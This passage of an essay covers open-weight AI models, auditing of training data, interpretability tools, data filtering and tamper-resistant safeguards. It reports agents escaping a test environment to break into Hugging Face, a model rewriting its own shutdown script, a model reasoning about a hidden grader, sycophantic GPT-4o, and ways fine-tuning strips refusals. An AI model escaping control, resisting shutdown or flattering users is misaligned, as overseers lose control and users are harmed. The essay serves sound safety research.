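Debian's text also argues that only people with the data and training software can repair a fault at its origin. If a model discriminates against a group of people, a distributor can't correct the cause and has to wait for the original developer. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages because of a fault in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the model's activations, which suggested that it was treating these users as native speakers of another language. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

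An outsider with the weights might have found the first clue and could have fine-tuned the model to answer in English, but only someone with the data could have found the faulty examples. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes data analysis, questioning and the study of a model's internals as complementary, and says that combining them is still a largely unsolved problem.

### Harmless-looking data

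The amount of data limits what auditors can do with it. At ten seconds per document, one person would need about 1,000 years, without breaks, to look at everything OLMoTrace searches. Auditors must therefore rely on programs that search for specific things, but data can affect a model in ways that nobody would think to search for.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on these numbers, which contained nothing about cats. The second model sometimes developed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and showed it in a Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a Gemma model.

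An auditor could read all of those numbers and find nothing wrong. Knowing which model produced them and what instructions it had would help more, but that information is easy to leave out of a dataset. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, auditors may be able to worry less about data used in other kinds of training. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't give details of how its fine-tuning service works.

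The auditor also has to trust that the developer hasn't left troublesome documents out of the published data, because proving this exactly is still slow or expensive for large models.

### Reading the model instead

If people could read a model directly, they would need its training data less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made progress on this in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces

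loss = ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on the model from the auditing game. Without access to the training data, agents using the tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents using other tools. Some of the tool's descriptions named the invented Oxford study. These results weaken the earlier conclusion that auditors need the data to win, but agents with the tool still failed in most attempts, and it worked at only one of the two layers tested.

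The descriptions can also be wrong and sometimes mention details that the model never saw, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method is now common in audits before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

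Some researchers train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) does this for the weight changes from fine-tuning. In tests for *Introspection Adapters* (2026), adding just one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled how often models reported their own behaviours. So the knowledge seems to be in the model already, although an auditor would still want to check the model's reports.

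Understanding the weights is more difficult. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's paper called this "extremely ambitious and unlikely to scale", because researchers had mostly managed it only for small or toy models. By October 2026, researchers could use the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) to split a language model's weights into simple parts and study what each one does, though the method will probably need more work before it suits larger models. If it scales, people will be able to read weights a little more like source code. That would meet only part of Allbery's demand, because knowing how a model works doesn't reveal how its developers chose and labelled their examples.

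### Private access for appointed auditors

Developers who don't want to publish their weights or data could show them to appointed auditors instead. For example, a hospital could let an auditor read its patients' letters under a duty of confidentiality.

Auditors who work inside a company can see things that even a fully open release leaves out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they could check the integrity of training data, watch how staff design training, and compare written policies with what people do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access to checkpoints would let auditors follow how a model's behaviour changes during training. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that giving more people, including a company's own auditors, access to weights and training systems could lead to catastrophic misuse.

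In practice, outside auditors have had much less access than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) set out a series of access levels for them. It found that no leading company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than the lowest level requires, or to have given outsiders more than 20 working days for an evaluation.

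Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation later that year, after autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

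Someone who audits published weights can decide what to test, when to test it and what to report without the developer's agreement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the argument that evaluations gain credibility when many developers can review them. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Open models also help researchers develop the methods that private auditors use. For example, Khilar, an independent researcher, could develop a backdoor test on SmolLM2 without asking Hugging Face.

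Private access could be as good as publication, or better, for questions that auditors choose to ask and have the time and data to answer. It is much less useful to people with questions of their own. A writer who suspects that a model learned from her book would have to persuade the auditors to look for it and then trust their answer. If the developer had published the data, she could search it for a few sentences from the book herself.

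## How easily safeguards can be removed, and what publication changes

Other developers can build on an open-weight model by training it further, but anyone who downloads it can also train away its safeguards, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests. Research since 2023 has found that ordinary refusal training costs little to undo.

A company that keeps its weights private can also screen questions and answers with separate software, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers can publish such software along with the weights, but users can switch it off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent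 of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Once the weights are public, a developer can count only on the protection it built into them, and that protection has to survive further training.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

Like the fine-tuning that stops a chatbot from discussing Acme, refusal training mostly suppresses what a model knows instead of removing it. It rewards the model for declining certain requests, not for losing the knowledge needed to answer them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, this is why some developers now try to stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

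Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. To get past a refusal, someone only has to undo the later training that taught the model to refuse, but to restore filtered knowledge, they have to find reliable text on the subject and train the model on it.

Filtering takes a lot of computing power and access to the whole training process. In practice, only a model's original developer can do it, unless that developer publishes the data and code.

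### How O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, but the team used different filters to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. To measure what the models had learned, the team tested them with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

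The filtering had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of suspect terms, and over 90 per cent passed. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two suspect terms, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. Many of those documents were harmless, but the team preferred removing too many to missing harmful ones.

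The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, with no measurable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading. The team then trained them further on relevant biology text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best later-stage defences the team tried. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the later-stage defences. This resistance to unrelated training also helps ordinary users, because a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can weaken the safeguards by accident.

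Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps very many, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous collection might take much more expertise to assemble. But nobody has measured how much protection the difficulty of getting such text provides.

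### What filtering doesn't stop

The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Circuit breaking, a later-stage defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering generally worked better than using either alone. But every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text.

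They suggest that the model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly. This is probably true of a simple fact, but it is less convincing for a long technical problem, where a model might help someone understand documents they couldn't follow alone. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested how much a large model's lack of knowledge about a subject reduces its ability to find and use information about it.

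Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on specialised scientific facts because these appear in only a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues similarly find, from a wider set of studies, that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies or very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

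O'Brien and colleagues also found that, contrary to their expectations, adding documents with false biology did not protect the models better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

Rathi and Radford used the models they had trained without medical words to test whether a model needs to know about a subject to recognise a request it should refuse. These models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Filtering also reduced medical ability more in larger models. Both results are encouraging, but these models and O'Brien's are far smaller than today's leading open-weight models.

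OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. Before training its open-weight model gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets to about half their size. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all of the relevant text.

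### Whether missing information guarantees resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the explanation for O'Brien's result. They prove that a model can contain no information about an answer and still learn it almost immediately. Their simplest example has one weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x* itself, and the model predicts

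prediction = *a* × *x*

The developer releases the model with *a* = 0. It predicts 0 every time, so nobody can learn anything about the correct answer from it. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. With a learning rate of 1, the ordinary training rule gives

new *a* = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

After a single step, the model is now right every time. So a developer can't guarantee slow relearning just by showing that the information is missing. They would also have to show how the weights respond to further training.

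In a large network, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of O'Brien's models without changing any of their answers. In short training runs, this removed or reversed most of the filtered model's advantage. With the rewritten weights, the filtered model got 54 per cent of new biology questions right, compared with 60 per cent for the original unfiltered model. The results varied by several points between runs.

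These runs were much shorter than O'Brien's longest tests, so they don't settle how the models would compare after 10,000 steps. But they weaken the claim that missing knowledge alone explains the resistance. Rosati and colleagues still think filtering can be useful. Their proof rules out a guarantee based only on missing information, but a filter can help without a guarantee.

### Training weights to resist change

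Most developers can't afford to retrain from scratch on filtered data, so researchers have also proposed dozens of methods for tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make finished models harder to change. Some methods train the model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards, and others are designed to remove or scramble its knowledge of a subject.

These methods have done much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure. Inventors may test only the attacks they considered when designing a defence, while outside testers can try others.

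In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. All 21 could be made to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of their general ability. The team then applied seven defences to other copies of the models. Some helped against deliberately weak tampering, but none withstood full-strength tampering while keeping the model useful. Two defences badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still failed to protect them. The tests covered defences based on refusal but not those based on filtering training data, and most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer.

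Better methods may come, but what they can achieve may be limited. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves limits on one approach, which tries to slow down further training, and suggests that cryptography or changes to the network's design may be more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still find it hard to measure how robust a safeguard is, so a developer may not know whether its own defence works.

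### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail, and test what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made private versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a model as good from scratch.

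OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss models with o3, then one of the company's leading closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it scored a point higher. On four outside tests, the two had about the same average score. The extra training made little difference in computer security, and no version solved any of the harder network exercises without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either area.

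OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the competing models to their limits, so they probably overstated the altered gpt-oss's lead. But they admit they may have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had limited data and used fairly simple tools. They also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

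Such a test can measure only what the developer can get the model to do at the time. Once the weights are published, people will still have them when better training methods and tools appear. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test and withdraw the model if the result changes.

Comparing each model with those already available can also let risk build up. If every new release is only 3 per cent more capable than the best existing open model, then after ten releases the best open model is 34 per cent more capable, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk too.

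Few developers report doing anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported a test of what people could do by altering the model. Six families' documentation had at least a sentence about choosing data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have done more than they documented.

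The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI, calls worst-case testing necessary before release. It also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since the developer can't control how people use or change it. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights, even if the company has already approved the model for its own online service. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones.

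### What each component adds

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which included a guide to what people could do with each component of a model. They wanted developers and standards bodies to make a separate decision about when to release each one. Later research on filtering helps clarify what components other than the weights add.

| Component | How it could help misuse | How it could help safety |
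|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Anyone can run the model unobserved and train it further | Outsiders can test the model and develop defences |
| Refusal-training examples | Very little, since people can remove refusals without them | Others can check what the refusals cover and repeat the training after adapting the model |
| Training code and settings | A recipe for people who can afford the computing | Outsiders can find mistakes and try improvements on small models |
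| Training data after filtering | Saves some work in collecting text | Outsiders can search for dangerous text that the filter missed |
| The filter | May help someone recognise the text it removes | Others can test, improve and reuse it |
| Removed documents | Could help someone restore the missing knowledge | Outsiders can see what the filter removed by mistake |

Someone with the data and code could retrain a model without the data filter. For models like O'Brien's, this would take about 1,800 times as much computing as the longest further training the team tested. Anyone who could do it could also download an existing model trained on unfiltered data, which would take far less computing. So once the weights are public, publishing the data and code adds little risk from people with ordinary resources.

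Publishing a complete training recipe may add more risk from a government or a large company. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an adversary with over a million dollars couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, partly for lack of expertise. A complete recipe would supply some of that expertise. Repeating Olmo 3's published base training would cost about $2.1 million, which such an adversary might have. If a model is well ahead of all others, its training code could be nearly as sensitive as its weights.

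The data and code have clear safety benefits. O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies mention filtering without explaining what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. With the filtered data and code, outsiders could look for dangerous pages that got through and test whether a better filter catches more.

The removed documents are the most awkward item to publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but held back the removed documents as a precaution. Withholding them gives only partial protection when they came from public web pages, but it avoids giving people a ready-made collection. Even a definition of source that includes all the training data wouldn't include these documents, because the filtered model never trained on them. A developer could show them to appointed auditors and publish everything else.

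### Modifiable and tamper-resistant

Depending on how a developer makes weights resistant to modification, they may conflict with a definition of open source that requires a modifiable form.

Filtering causes little conflict. A model without knowledge of dangerous biology is like a program without a particular feature. The developer hasn't withheld a better form of the model, and users can still fine-tune it for other purposes. They can also add the missing subject if they have the text. Having to do so can burden someone with a good reason to want that knowledge, such as a vaccine researcher, but the preferred-form test has never required a program to be equally easy to change in every way.

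Tamper-resistant training is harder to defend under these definitions. Suppose a developer trains an ordinary model, makes a second version that resists changes, and publishes only the second. The developer would almost certainly use the first for its own further work. The published weights then fail Hartman's parity condition, which rules out a form if the developer is holding back a better one. They also resemble deliberately obfuscated code, which the Open Source Definition does not allow, though here the developer's purpose is safety.

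The conflict is sharpest for people who say weights are the source because they are easy to fine-tune. A defence that made fine-tuning very difficult would greatly weaken that argument. Anyone with enough money could still modify a fully open model by retraining it from the data and code, but they could also leave out the defence when they did. The defence would therefore stop only people who couldn't afford to retrain the model.

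*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers of powerful open-weight models should treat building in durable safeguards as a responsibility that comes with openness. A safeguard meant to stop users from changing the model for certain purposes is incompatible with the GNU Project's freedoms. A developer could still publish a model that resists such changes under a permissive licence and call it open-weight, without claiming that the weights are its preferred form for modification. For now the disagreement is mostly about principle, because no tested method makes weights resist determined attempts to change them for long.

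### The arguments for release and for restraint

Supporters of open release argue that it makes safety research possible outside a few companies. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the most capable of its time. Much of the work on defences described above also needed open weights.

Open weights can help defenders directly too. A hospital's security team can run a model on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its software, without sending confidential code to another company. Open release also spreads power. If only a few firms control the best models, they decide who may use them and on what terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods partly because they let many people take part in development and safety work. The company publishes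 open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in this view.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also break their safeguards. This is a good reason to improve those services, but a company can still check what its customers upload, close their accounts or withdraw the model, which it can't do once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

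The strongest argument for restraint is that nobody can recall a published model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version, which it couldn't have done for users of its published model gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected model, but people who built on the old one have to choose to switch, and those who prefer the flawed version can keep using it.

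Altered open models are already causing harm. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. For the most dangerous uses of language models, such as help with biological weapons, the argument for restraint relies more on tests and how bad the outcome would be.

If one company withholds its weights, another may soon publish a similar model, so it is unclear how long withholding them delays access to similar capabilities. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate from July that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security. Hedlin adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones instead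 of leaving that work to others.

But the gap between two release dates does not measure the delay for a particular group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims that restriction gains time should say whom it delays, what else those people could use, and what defenders could do in the meantime. A government with its own models might lose no time, while a small criminal group or a small hospital's security team might have to wait for the next open release. The paper lists six quantities that its own model of the decision needs but nobody has measured.

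Some developers now release models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to approved security partners, then opened it to more users through its online service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.AI could have withdrawn the model at any point before that last step. But researchers the company hadn't chosen had to wait until the weights were published to start any work that needed them.
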